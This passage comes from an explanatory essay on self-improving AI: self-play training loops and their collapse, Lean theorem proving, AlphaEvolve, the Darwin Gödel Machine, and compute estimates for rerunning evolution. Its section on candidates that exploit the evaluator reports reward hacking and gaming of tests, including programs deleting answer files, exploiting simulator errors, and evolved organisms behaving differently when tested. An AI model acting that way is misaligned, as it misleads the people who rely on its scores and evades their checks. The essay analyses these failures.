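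A language model learning to reason needs a source of problems at the right level and a way to check whether its answers are correct, neither of which it has by default.

### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to supply both by having one language model write and solve its own programming puzzles and using a Python interpreter to check the work.

The proposer gets a few of its own earlier puzzles and instructions to write something different. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose a program squares a number and adds one. In a deduction puzzle, the solver gets the program and the input 3, and must predict the output, 10. In an abduction puzzle, it gets the program and the output 10, and must find an input that produces it, so both 3 and −3 are correct. In an induction puzzle, it gets several input-output pairs and a short description,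 and must write a program that also works on pairs it wasn't given.

Before the solver sees a puzzle, the system runs the program to check that it works and to obtain the correct output. It rejects programs that use certain risky software packages, and runs each program twice to make sure that the output doesn't change. The solver then makes its attempts, and Python checks them. Finally, reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, apart from penalties for bad formatting. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the solver's average success rate on the puzzle:

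- 0, if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1
- 1 − *s*, otherwise.

Puzzles that the solver always or never solves earn the proposer nothing. For other puzzles, the proposer earns one minus the solver's success rate, so three successes in eight attempts earn 0.625 and one success earns 0.875. The proposer therefore does best by writing puzzles that are almost impossible, although Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty.

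The researchers gave the system one puzzle to start from, a program that returns its input. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model that Alibaba had already trained heavily on code, and tested them on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks.

| Parameters | Average before | Average after | Gain | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | +5.7 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
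| 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | +10.2 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | +13.2 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

Larger models gained more, even though the 14-billion-parameter model started no higher than the 7-billion one. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although every training puzzle was about code. The 7-billion model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems people collected. These results are evidence that a system can pose its own problems (premise 2 of the bootstrapping argument) and that skill learned on them can carry over to a related field.

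But "zero data" describes only the last stage of training. The models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, including a lot of mathematics, and the self-made puzzles may mostly have taught them to use it. One of the paper's comparisons is consistent with this. Self-play raised the score of the general version of the 7-billion-parameter model from 39.8 to about 46.8, while Alibaba's post-trained version of the same model, which learned to follow instructions in the usual way, scores 46.7. So for this model, self-play did about as well as ordinary post-training. That is impressive for a method without human examples, but it isn't evidence that self-play took the model beyond human knowledge.

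### Loops that collapse

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of such a loop that keeps it stable. They used a 4-billion-parameter model and one kind of puzzle, predicting what a Python program will print. In some runs, a filter admitted a puzzle to the training set only if its program ran without error and gave the same output twice. In others, the system accepted any puzzle it could read.

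The researchers also varied how the rewards were set. The solver's reward depended either on whether its answer matched the program's true output or on how many of its own 16 attempts agreed. In the second case, an answer it gave 12 times earned 12/16. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. They ran seven combinations, then repeated them in a mini-language of 15 operators where every program outputs exactly one whole number.

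| Filter | Solver marked by | Proposer marked by | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, mini-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | true output | true output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | own agreement | true output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | own agreement | own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | true output | true output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | true output | own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
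| Off | own agreement | true output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | own agreement | own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

All three Python runs with the filter learned, and all four without it ended up far worse than the untrained model. Comparing Python with the mini-language helps separate two causes of this collapse. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, it collapsed in both languages, because the easiest way to agree was to settle on one answer, right or wrong. In Python, after about 200 training steps, it agreed with itself nearly every time and was almost never correct. When the solver was rewarded for predicting the true output, it collapsed only in Python, because the proposer had filled the training set with programs whose output varies from run to run, which no solver can learn to predict.

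Without the filter, a solver that graded itself by agreement among its own answers collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues think this happened because such a proposer writes clean, simple puzzles, on which the solver most easily agrees with itself.

With the filter on, self-marking did almost as well as marking by the true answer, at 0.67 against 0.71. The filter checks the questions by running the code, so these loops still depended on a verifier, although it didn't check the answers. The result is therefore less encouraging than it looks for fields without an answer key.

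The filter didn't have to be perfect. When it let through 5% of the faulty programs, accuracy hardly changed, and at 20% it was still 0.65. At 40% it fell to 0.004. Even then, the average score on a wider set of tests was slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only that average could have missed the collapse.

Even the stable runs stopped improving. The model in the best run learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer was still contributing new puzzles, then more slowly until about step 440 by practising on old ones, and then hardly at all. Late in training, fewer than 1% of newly written puzzles qualified for the training set. Loosening the filter didn't help, even when the researchers waited until the model was stable. Pu and colleagues conclude that the proposer had run out of useful new puzzles, and suggest occasionally giving it some from outside.

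### R-Zero and the fourth round

In R-Zero, a 2025 system that practises mathematics, a "questioner" writes problems and a solver answers each one several times. The system treats the most common answer as correct, with no interpreter to check it. If a share *p* of the answers match it, the questioner's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, minus a penalty for near-duplicate problems. The reward is highest when half the answers match.

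In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this loop for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on 500 mathematics problems it hadn't seen. Accuracy rose to 43.0% at round 4, then fell to 38.3% by round 8 and 28.9% by round 15. The model also lost solutions it could once find. With eight attempts at each problem, it solved 75.4% at least once at round 4 but only 55.6% at round 15. The average number of different correct methods it found per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Five other self-training methods showed the same rise, plateau and decline.

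Wang and colleagues blame a lack of anything new to learn. After each round they trained a small language model on the problems and answers it had produced, then measured how much harder the next round's material was for it to predict:

*C*ₜ = average difficulty of round *t* − average difficulty of round *t* − 1.

If the small model is accurate, *C*ₜ equals the difference between the two rounds' material plus the change in the material's variety, so a loss of variety can cancel out new material. In the R-Zero run, *C*ₜ reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Stopping once *C*ₜ had stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds raised average accuracy across six methods from 39.0% to 46.3%. *C*ₜ is a useful warning, but stopping prevents the damage only by ending the learning.

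*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with another method. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 on mathematics tests by its third round of self-training, but further rounds added little or made it worse. The paper suggests that errors were accumulating in the answers the model had generated for itself.

All these models are small, and most runs last for days or less, so a leading company's system might keep improving for much longer. In Absolute Zero, the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off on puzzles like those it had trained on, while the larger ones were still improving after 200 steps. But the collapse experiments give a definite reason for doubt, because a loop that treats its majority answer as the truth has nothing to correct it when the majority is wrong.

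### Model collapse, and why real data prevents it

Training repeatedly on unchecked output causes a related problem, model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each model learns only from text written by the previous one, rare content disappears first and the text eventually becomes nonsense. This happens partly because each model learns from a limited sample. If something appears in one document in a thousand, a sample of a thousand documents has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained on that sample can't learn the missing content or pass it on, and the next model starts with even less.

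Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this happens because each generation throws away the earlier data. They compared it with a procedure that keeps the original human data and adds each generation's output to the pile. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulates, the *i*th batch is only one part in *i* of the total, so its random errors add only 1/*i*² as much to the model's squared error. The total can't exceed

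1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first generation. Their experiments with language models and image generators agreed that accumulating data avoids collapse.

So a company that keeps its human data has little reason to fear this kind of collapse. But in the simple model, the error never falls below its starting level, because the procedure doesn't select good output over bad. To improve on its original data, a system also needs a way to make that selection, such as the final score in AlphaZero's games or the code interpreter in Absolute Zero.

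### Does the loop need to be opened?

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a loop keeps improving only if each round contains more to learn than the last. According to the paper, this requires three things. First, writing and checking problems must stay easier than solving them, and the problem-writer and checker must improve along with the solver. Second, the model must grow, or think for longer, as the material gets richer. Third, the system must look for information outside itself, for example by finding documents about topics it keeps getting wrong.

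In small experiments with Absolute Zero's puzzles, Liu and colleagues estimated the training material's epiplexity, a measure of how much learnable structure it contains. Stronger models wrote puzzles with higher epiplexity, and induction puzzles had much more than the other two kinds. Over repeated rounds of self-play, though, epiplexity went up and down instead of rising steadily, and the solver got worse. They acknowledge that few people have tested this new measure and that learnable structure isn't always useful.

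Their claim that a closed loop is "bounded by information already present in the current system" seems too strong for domains with exact rules. Epiplexity is interesting largely because computation can create it, and AlphaZero went from the rules of chess to superhuman play without studying any human games. The claim is more convincing for a model of fixed size, which can store only a limited amount of information, and for questions about the world, where the data-processing inequality applies.

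Outside material does seem to help in practice. When a loop stopped learning, Wang and colleagues restarted it by adding problems similar to those the model was getting wrong, and the model's average score in mathematics rose from 53.6 to 55.7. Yu and colleagues asked several leading models to write 1,000 instructions each and measured their variety with a score that roughly counts the different kinds of instruction. The most varied set written without examples scored 12.0. A set written using a pool of 175 example tasks scored 29.1, more than the pool's own 20.0. So human examples can lead a model to write a wider range of instructions, including kinds that the examples don't contain.

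A lack of trustworthy checks is a more serious obstacle. Yu and colleagues surveyed research on self-play and found most of it in fields like mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. They also tested language models as judges on 150 cases designed to make them prefer a worse answer because it was longer, better formatted or more confident. On average, the judges chose correctly between 36% and 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Giving them explicit criteria raised this to between 64% and 84%, which still leaves plenty of mistakes for a learner to exploit. Good criteria are also difficult to write in a field where nobody yet knows what a better answer looks like.

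### Mathematics checked by proof software

Outside games, mathematics is the strongest case for closed loops, because software can check a proof of any length without being given the answer in advance. The most widely used proof checker is Lean, which has its own formal language.

AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that generated a hundred million proofs using such a checker, attempted the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved three of the six, including the hardest, and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth. Mathematicians marked the solutions under the competition's rules and awarded them 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours for all six problems.

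AlphaProof did some of its learning while working on the hard problems. In a closed loop, a language model wrote many variations of the problem, and the system trained on those it could prove until it could solve the original. But AlphaProof's general training began with about a million problems that people had written, which software turned into tens of millions of formal statements.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied how to keep such a loop going. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean, based on human problems from school to undergraduate level. In each round, the model attempted every theorem eight times. For each theorem not yet proved, a second copy of the model, the "conjecturer", wrote an easier related problem for the first copy to practise on.

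A third copy, the "guide", scored these practice problems for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer's reward was the guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score. The difficulty score was one minus the solver's success rate, except that it was zero for problems the solver never proved and for the easiest 30%.

The guide was there to keep the conjecturer from writing problems that were difficult enough to earn a reward but taught the solver little. Without it, the conjecturer learned to write long, tangled statements made of several claims joined by "or". Late in training, over 80% of its problems had this form, compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions had become nearly ten times as long. With the guide, the problems stayed about as simple as the originals.

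The researchers ran the loop for 200 rounds and over six billion tokens, much longer than earlier experiments. It overtook the estimated ceiling of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated ceiling was 7% higher. The gain seems to have depended on the conjecturer. When it didn't see the unproved theorems, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers stopped training it, as in AlphaProof, the solver soon mastered every problem the conjecturer could write. The guide raised the estimated ceiling only from 65.5% to 67.1%. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so this effect is probably real but small.

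Two of their other comparisons are weaker than they sound. After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more theorems than a version nearly a hundred times larger. But the small model had about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes, while the larger one had four attempts. Self-play also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. Reinforcement learning scores zero on these by definition, and its run used half as many attempts as self-play.

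Lean checked every proof in the experiment, so the successes are about as certain as any result in AI research. But Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Software had translated these theorems from ordinary language, and the researchers used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to remove those that translation errors had made unprovable. Some unprovable theorems probably remain, and if so, part of the apparent ceiling comes from errors in the test. A mistranslation can also make a theorem easier than the original, so that a valid proof establishes less than it seems to.

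If the estimated ceiling is right, the loop will leave about a third of the theorems unproved however long it runs. Bailey and colleagues expect harder mathematics to need a guide that also learns, because the problems that make good stepping stones will change as the solver improves. Their guide stayed fixed, and the researchers had shaped it during a long trial run. They read the conjecturer's problems, noted their flaws, and rewrote the guide's instructions to score such problems lower.

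They hope to extend the method to other fields, including robot control. In Lean, the conjecturer only has to write a statement, because the checker already exists. For a robot, the conjecturer would have to supply a goal, a simulated world to attempt it in, and a way to tell whether the attempt succeeded.

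## What simulated evolution can find and what it costs

People choose the problem for an evolutionary algorithm, decide what counts as a good result and write an evaluator to measure it. The computer then searches for candidates that score well. Researchers used this method to design lenses, control robots and repair software long before language models could write code.

### How the search works

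*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of finding a stable gait for a legged robot. The search has four steps, the last three of which repeat.

1. **Population.** The computer starts with a set of candidate control programs, which may be random.
2. **Variation.** It copies some of them and makes small random changes to the copies. It may also combine parts of two candidates.
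3. **Scoring.** It runs each new candidate in a simulator, and the evaluator measures how far the robot walks before it falls. Researchers in this field call the evaluator a fitness function.
4. **Selection.** The candidates that walked furthest become the parents of the next generation, and most of the others disappear.

Simulated evolution works when small improvements add up. Suppose a design consists of 100 on-off switches with one correct setting, and its score is the number of switches in the right position. Guessing whole designs at random would take about 10³⁰ tries. A search that repeatedly flips one random switch, and keeps the change only if the score rises, needs about 450. But if the score shows only whether the whole design is correct, almost every design scores zero and the search does no better than guessing.

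In most real designs, one change may help only in combination with another. A search that always builds on the best candidate can get stuck at a design that no small change improves. Evolutionary algorithms therefore usually keep a varied population, including some candidates that currently score badly.

### Letting a language model propose the changes

Random changes to a computer program nearly always break it. Researchers used to write special rules for how to change programs, but good rules are hard to design and differ from one subject to another. A language model trained on a lot of code can instead generate changes that a programmer might try.

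AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes the evaluator (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The system then repeatedly changes those parts and runs the evaluator on the results.

1. It picks one program from a store of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
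2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model suggests edits. AlphaEvolve used two versions of Google's Gemini, a fast one for many suggestions and a slower one for better suggestions.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program. Easy tests come first, so that bad candidates don't use up time on hard ones.
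5. The new program goes into the store with its score.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how the store is designed to preserve variety. The store balances a program's score against differences in properties such as length and complexity, so a mediocre program of an unusual type can survive.

Informed suggestions greatly reduce the number of tests that simulated evolution needs. FunSearch, DeepMind's previous system, used small language models to evolve a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and needed millions of suggestions. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands. Because it tests fewer candidates, it can spend around 100 hours of computing on each one, whereas FunSearch's tests had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor.

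Evolution still contributes to AlphaEvolve's results. When Novikov and colleagues kept giving the model the same starting program instead of its best earlier attempts, AlphaEvolve did worse on both problems they tried. Using only a small model also worsened its results on one of them, matrix multiplication.

### What AlphaEvolve found

DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, most of which involve finding an object with the best possible score on some measure. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were tiny. For example, the best known bound for a problem posed by Paul Erdős went from 0.380926 to 0.380924, and the record for how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions rose from 592 to 593.

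For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the answer, rather than the answer itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer found so far. Early programs tended to make large gains from poor starting points, and later ones mostly made fine adjustments.

The most famous result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Programs can apply AlphaEvolve's method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix, so the saving compounds. Other methods also use fewer than 49 multiplications, but programs can't apply them this way. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices involves six levels of blocks, so AlphaEvolve's method needs only (48/49)⁶,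 or about 88%, as many multiplications as Strassen's. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known method for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes.

These results are good evidence that a machine with an exact evaluator can go beyond human knowledge without new observations. Mathematicians had been trying to improve on Strassen's 49 multiplications for 56 years. But AlphaEvolve searches for objects that score well, which is only part of mathematics. For example, finding an arrangement of 593 spheres doesn't prove that 594 can't fit.

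AlphaEvolve also improved Google's own computing. A machine in a data centre can run out of memory while some of its processors are idle, so jobs that need memory can't use them. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula that ranks machines for each new job. It tested candidates in a simulator that used past records from Google's data centres, and Google then checked the winner on more recent records. Once in use, the formula recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. This confirmed the simulator's prediction, though few problems have such complete records.

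Another task was to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on a chip. A kernel's speed depends on how it divides its work into blocks. AlphaEvolve timed candidate rules for this directly on Google's AI chips, without a simulator, and found one that made an important Gemini kernel 23% faster on average than the expert-designed rule did. This took days instead of the months Google engineers had typically spent on such work. AlphaEvolve also sped up a different kernel, used when running a model, by 32%.

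The faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so Gemini helped make its successors faster to train. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and say the feedback takes months. If each round saved 1%, halving the training time would take 69 rounds. AlphaEvolve could speed this up by working on many parts of the system at once, but engineers usually find the biggest savings first, so later rounds would probably save less.

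The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested many of the problems given to AlphaEvolve and advised on how to present them. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve's results are weak support for premise 2 of the bootstrapping argument, that a system can set its own problems, because much of the skill lay in turning a vague aim into a score, which people did.

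Other researchers soon built similar systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several open-source ones, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on one company's models. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites EvoX, a March 2026 system described as "meta-evolution". Google also offers AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells them to start with working code that only needs to perform better.

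### An agent that rewrites its own code

Whereas AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it, the Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, improves its own code. It is named after a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an AI rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for nearly all changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. Jeff Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019, co-wrote the paper.

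The search starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and ordinary code that controls how the model works. At first the model has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads records of its own performance on a set of programming tasks, suggests a new feature, and adds it to its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on up to 200 if it does well. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

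After 80 rounds, the best agent could view and edit small parts of a file, make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose among them. Zhang and colleagues tested it on real programming problems from SWE-bench, and ran a separate search on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. They also took agents that had evolved on one benchmark and tested them on the other, and tried agents with different language models.

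| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The gains carried over to other models and tasks, so the search had found some generally useful ways of working. But scores from the search itself can exaggerate progress. The winning agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to choose it, but 30.7% on the whole benchmark. Because it was chosen as the best of 80 agents, its higher score probably reflected some luck as well as ability.

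Two comparisons suggest why the method worked. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents. The search also did worse when it kept only the latest working version. The line of agents that led to the highest scorer on SWE-bench twice included a version that scored lower than its parent, so a search that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line.

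However, the system improved only the instructions and tools around the language model, not the model itself, and such improvements can help only so much. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting future versions rewrite the code that trains the model, but each test might then require an expensive training run. One SWE-bench search with their existing system already took about two weeks.

Later systems remove some of the other restrictions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the rules for choosing parents and managing the archive. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by scoring an agent's whole line of descendants, which makes sense if a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent, covered in the same survey, changes its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports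 that Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and calls the result "fully open-ended". That description seems too strong if people still supply the tests used to judge the changes.

### Candidates that exploit the evaluator

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the evaluator was the common bottleneck. Systems improved most where a formal check was available and least where a model had to judge itself. Nearly all the papers studied improvement against a fixed external standard. The sample favours recent work and includes some irrelevant papers, but the survey's main finding agrees with the results of the self-play experiments that collapsed.

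A search selects whatever scores well, including candidates that score well because of a mistake in the evaluator. Lehman and colleagues collected many firsthand examples from researchers. In one, Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump, and scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some of the winners were tall towers that didn't move. He then scored creatures by the height reached by the block that had started lowest, and the search produced creatures with a heavy top on a long pole. They toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

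Software tests have similar gaps. Researchers used a program called GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program, and checked whether the numbers in the repaired program's output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In another experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the answers in a set of files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score.

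A candidate can also score well by exploiting errors in the simulator. Robert Feldt tried to evolve a system for braking aircraft landing on a carrier, and got almost perfect results suspiciously quickly. The winning designs applied a force so large that the computer couldn't store the number and recorded it as zero. The simulation therefore showed no strain on the plane or the pilot, although in a real landing that force would have destroyed the plane and killed the pilot.

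Charles Ofria's experiment is more worrying, because the candidates came to behave differently during the test. He was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever one mutated, he measured its speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because he used the same inputs in every test and the organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. When he varied the inputs, organisms evolved that did the tasks which sped up copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. The organisms didn't need to understand the test, because it removed only those that copied themselves faster while being tested.

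More computing power doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one candidate in a million exploits a bug and gets a perfect score, while one in a billion solves the actual task. A random search will find the bug about a thousand times before it finds a solution, and a faster computer will only find the bug sooner. Selection makes this worse, because the first candidate to exploit the bug will have many descendants.

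Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so we can't tell from the collection how often evaluators fail. In most of the stories, the researchers found the fault and fixed it, but they usually noticed it because the result was absurd, such as a lens more than 20 metres thick. People might not notice a fault in a design they don't understand, and a system that has gone far beyond human knowledge would produce many such designs.

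A good evaluator can make exploits much less likely. In the data-centre project, AlphaEvolve could only rank machines that Google's software had already found suitable, so even a bad formula couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it. For the kernel that became 32% faster, AlphaEvolve checked each candidate's output against the original code on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. A language model may also avoid some exploits because it can infer what the user wants, though a more capable one could find subtler faults in the evaluator than random mutation would.

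### Running the evolution of intelligence again

A much more ambitious idea is to evolve intelligence from scratch in a large enough simulation, since evolution has already produced it once. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates this idea from a weaker argument from the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to build it by some method. Both arguments assume that intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard to evolve.

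Human existence seems to support that assumption, but it may not. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on most planets with life, or alternatively on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation determine what the observer sees. If *E* is the fact that observers find intelligence in their own past, then

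P(*E* | easy) = P(*E* | hard) = 1,

and the observation doesn't favour either hypothesis.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right calculation. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, and there would be far more observers if intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that the assumption therefore supports easy evolution almost regardless of the biological evidence, which some people will find hard to accept. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist, and the biological evidence matters more.

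Some of that evidence is encouraging. Octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent, though their last common ancestor was something like a flatworm. In slides on the same subject, Shulman argues that evolution can reach their level fairly easily from such an ancestor. But the step from there to human intelligence might be extremely unlikely, or the ancestor's nervous system might have been very unlikely to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could be hard to evolve.

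Even if evolution succeeded easily, repeating it could take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom start with 10¹⁹ insects, each with about 100,000 neurons, and multiply by ten to include other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. They estimate that simulating a billion years of this evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how detailed each neuron has to be. However, the inputs they list seem to give a lower end of about 10³⁴.

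Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the total instead. Over most of the history of animals with neurons, she reasoned, the typical ancestor was tiny, so she used nematode worms as a model. About 10²¹ of them are alive at once, and each nervous system does the equivalent of about 10⁴ FLOP per second. The period from the first neurons to humans is around 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million years, so

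10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's figure is 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large. If the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, they would reach it in a little over 20 years.

That growth almost certainly can't last that long. Shulman and Bostrom noted that ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, the same money would buy about a thousand times as much computation after 20 years, and spending would have to grow by the remaining factor of 2 × 10¹¹. Scaled up that much, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about 200,000 times the world's annual economic output. Rerunning evolution is therefore out of reach unless 10⁴¹ FLOP is a large overestimate.

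Simulated evolution may well need less than 10⁴¹ FLOP, which Cotra herself treats as an upper bound. Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. It also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Engineers could select directly for intelligence, discard hopeless candidates early, and avoid simulating an animal's entire life when a short test would do. They could also replace random mutations with a language model's suggestions, as AlphaEvolve does. Cotra's other estimates, which assume that developers scale up neural networks to something like the power of a human brain, have medians between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year, training runs would reach 10³¹ FLOP about six years after September 2025.

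Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding evolution's waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. A reduction of 25 orders seems too large, at least for Cotra's total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. It would leave 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a modern AI chip can do in about ten seconds. If that were enough, researchers would probably have evolved intelligence by accident already.

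The estimate could also be too low, because it counts only the animals' nervous systems. Evolution tested them in the real world, which a computer would have to simulate. For a worm with few neurons, simulating the surroundings could easily take more computation than simulating the brain. If simulating its body and the soil it touches took 10⁷ FLOP per second, a thousand times as much as its nervous system, the total would rise to 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a realistic world is necessary, and think that artificial tasks designed to reward reasoning would probably work better. Simple games would take very little computation to simulate, but nobody knows whether they could produce general intelligence.

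The compute needed also depends on how lucky Earth's history was. If a history like Earth's leads to human-level intelligence only once in a thousand attempts, simulated evolution would need, on average, a thousand times the compute of a single attempt.

These difficulties apply to a system that starts from nothing. An AI that already knows what people know could avoid most of them by starting with its own code and looking for improvements.

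### How long each test takes

A search that takes little compute can still be slow, because each generation depends on the scores of the one before. More computers can test more candidates at once, but the next generation can't start until the results come in, so the time each test takes limits how fast the search can go.

| Each generation takes | 1,000 generations take |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes |
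| 1 minute | 17 hours |
| 1 hour | 42 days |
| 1 day | 2.7 years |
| 1 week | 19 years |

Splitting each test across many machines can speed up the search. If AlphaEvolve spent 100 hours testing each candidate on a single machine, 1,000 generations would take more than 11 years. Dividing each test evenly among 100 machines would cut that to about 42 days. Novikov and colleagues say that many of their tests divide easily, for example when a candidate has to run from many random starting points. But some tests consist of steps that have to happen in order, so they can't be split this way.

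Better suggestions help more, because they reduce the number of generations. AlphaEvolve's changes to its matrix multiplication program took only 15 successive mutations. At one week each, 15 generations would take 15 weeks instead of 19 years. The search would still need enough equipment to test the candidates that fail. With 200 candidates in each generation, it would have to run 3,000 week-long tests, which would take 58 years with one laboratory setup or 15 weeks with 200.

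Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator, and note that scientists can simulate or automate only some experiments in the natural sciences. For example, if engineers have to leave a coating in seawater for a year to see whether it lasts, and no simulator can predict the result, 15 generations will take 15 years, however good the suggestions are.

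## How far simulation can replace experiment

If a simulator could reliably predict what a year in seawater does to a coating, a fifteen-year search for a better one might take days. Engineers already rely on simulators like this for bridges and computer chips. But simulations depart from reality for at least four reasons, and faster computers or better reasoning can address only some of them.

### Known laws that cost too much to compute

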